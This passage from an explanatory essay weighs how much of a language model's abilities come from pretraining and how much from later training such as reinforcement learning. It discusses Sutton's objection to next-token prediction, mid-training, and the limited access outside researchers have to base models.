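Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to learning from text. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. For example, a base model asked whether a bridge will hold predicts what an engineer might write, and it learns nothing if the bridge falls. He also said that next-token prediction isn't a real goal, because it doesn't involve changing the world. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one action better than another, so the system can't learn from experience.

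One reply is that text also records what happened, so predicting it can require predicting outcomes, as in Yudkowsky's example of a scientist's results. This blurs Sutton's distinction, although the text includes only the outcomes that people chose to write down.

Patel replied that a model trained to solve mathematical problems seems to have the goal of solving them, and that pretraining gives it a useful starting point. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further than Patel and argues that even pure prediction would eventually produce internal parts that steer, for example by directing attention to the most relevant part of a problem. That is possible, but directing attention is much less than having a goal in the world.

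Sutton's objection about goals applies best to base models. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards results, and a model that learns by running programs receives their actual results. But its weights usually stay fixed once people are using it, so it doesn't keep learning from experience as Sutton envisions. Yue and colleagues share some of his hopes for learning by acting, and suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might lead models to reasoning that their base models could not produce.

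### Dividing the credit

Pretraining can explain most of a model's knowledge, its grammar and its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since base models already have these. It also seems to provide many of the reasoning methods that later training makes reliable. o1's remaining difficulty with improbable answers suggests that the influence of pretraining can persist after later training. Later training accounts for much of a model's tendency to answer a question rather than continue it, and for the habit of working through a problem at length. It can also extend a skill to problems that the base model almost never solves.

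The boundary between pretraining and later training is becoming less clear. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which often keeps the next-token objective but uses higher-quality text or text formatted as instructions and answers. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such pages may pick up behaviors that another company's model learned through reinforcement learning.

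Outside researchers can't determine how much later training contributes to most leading systems, because companies publish little about their training data and often don't release the base models. For example, they can't repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude's base model, because Anthropic has not released it. Even for Qwen, whose base models are public, Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the base model solved the easier problems or had memorized them.
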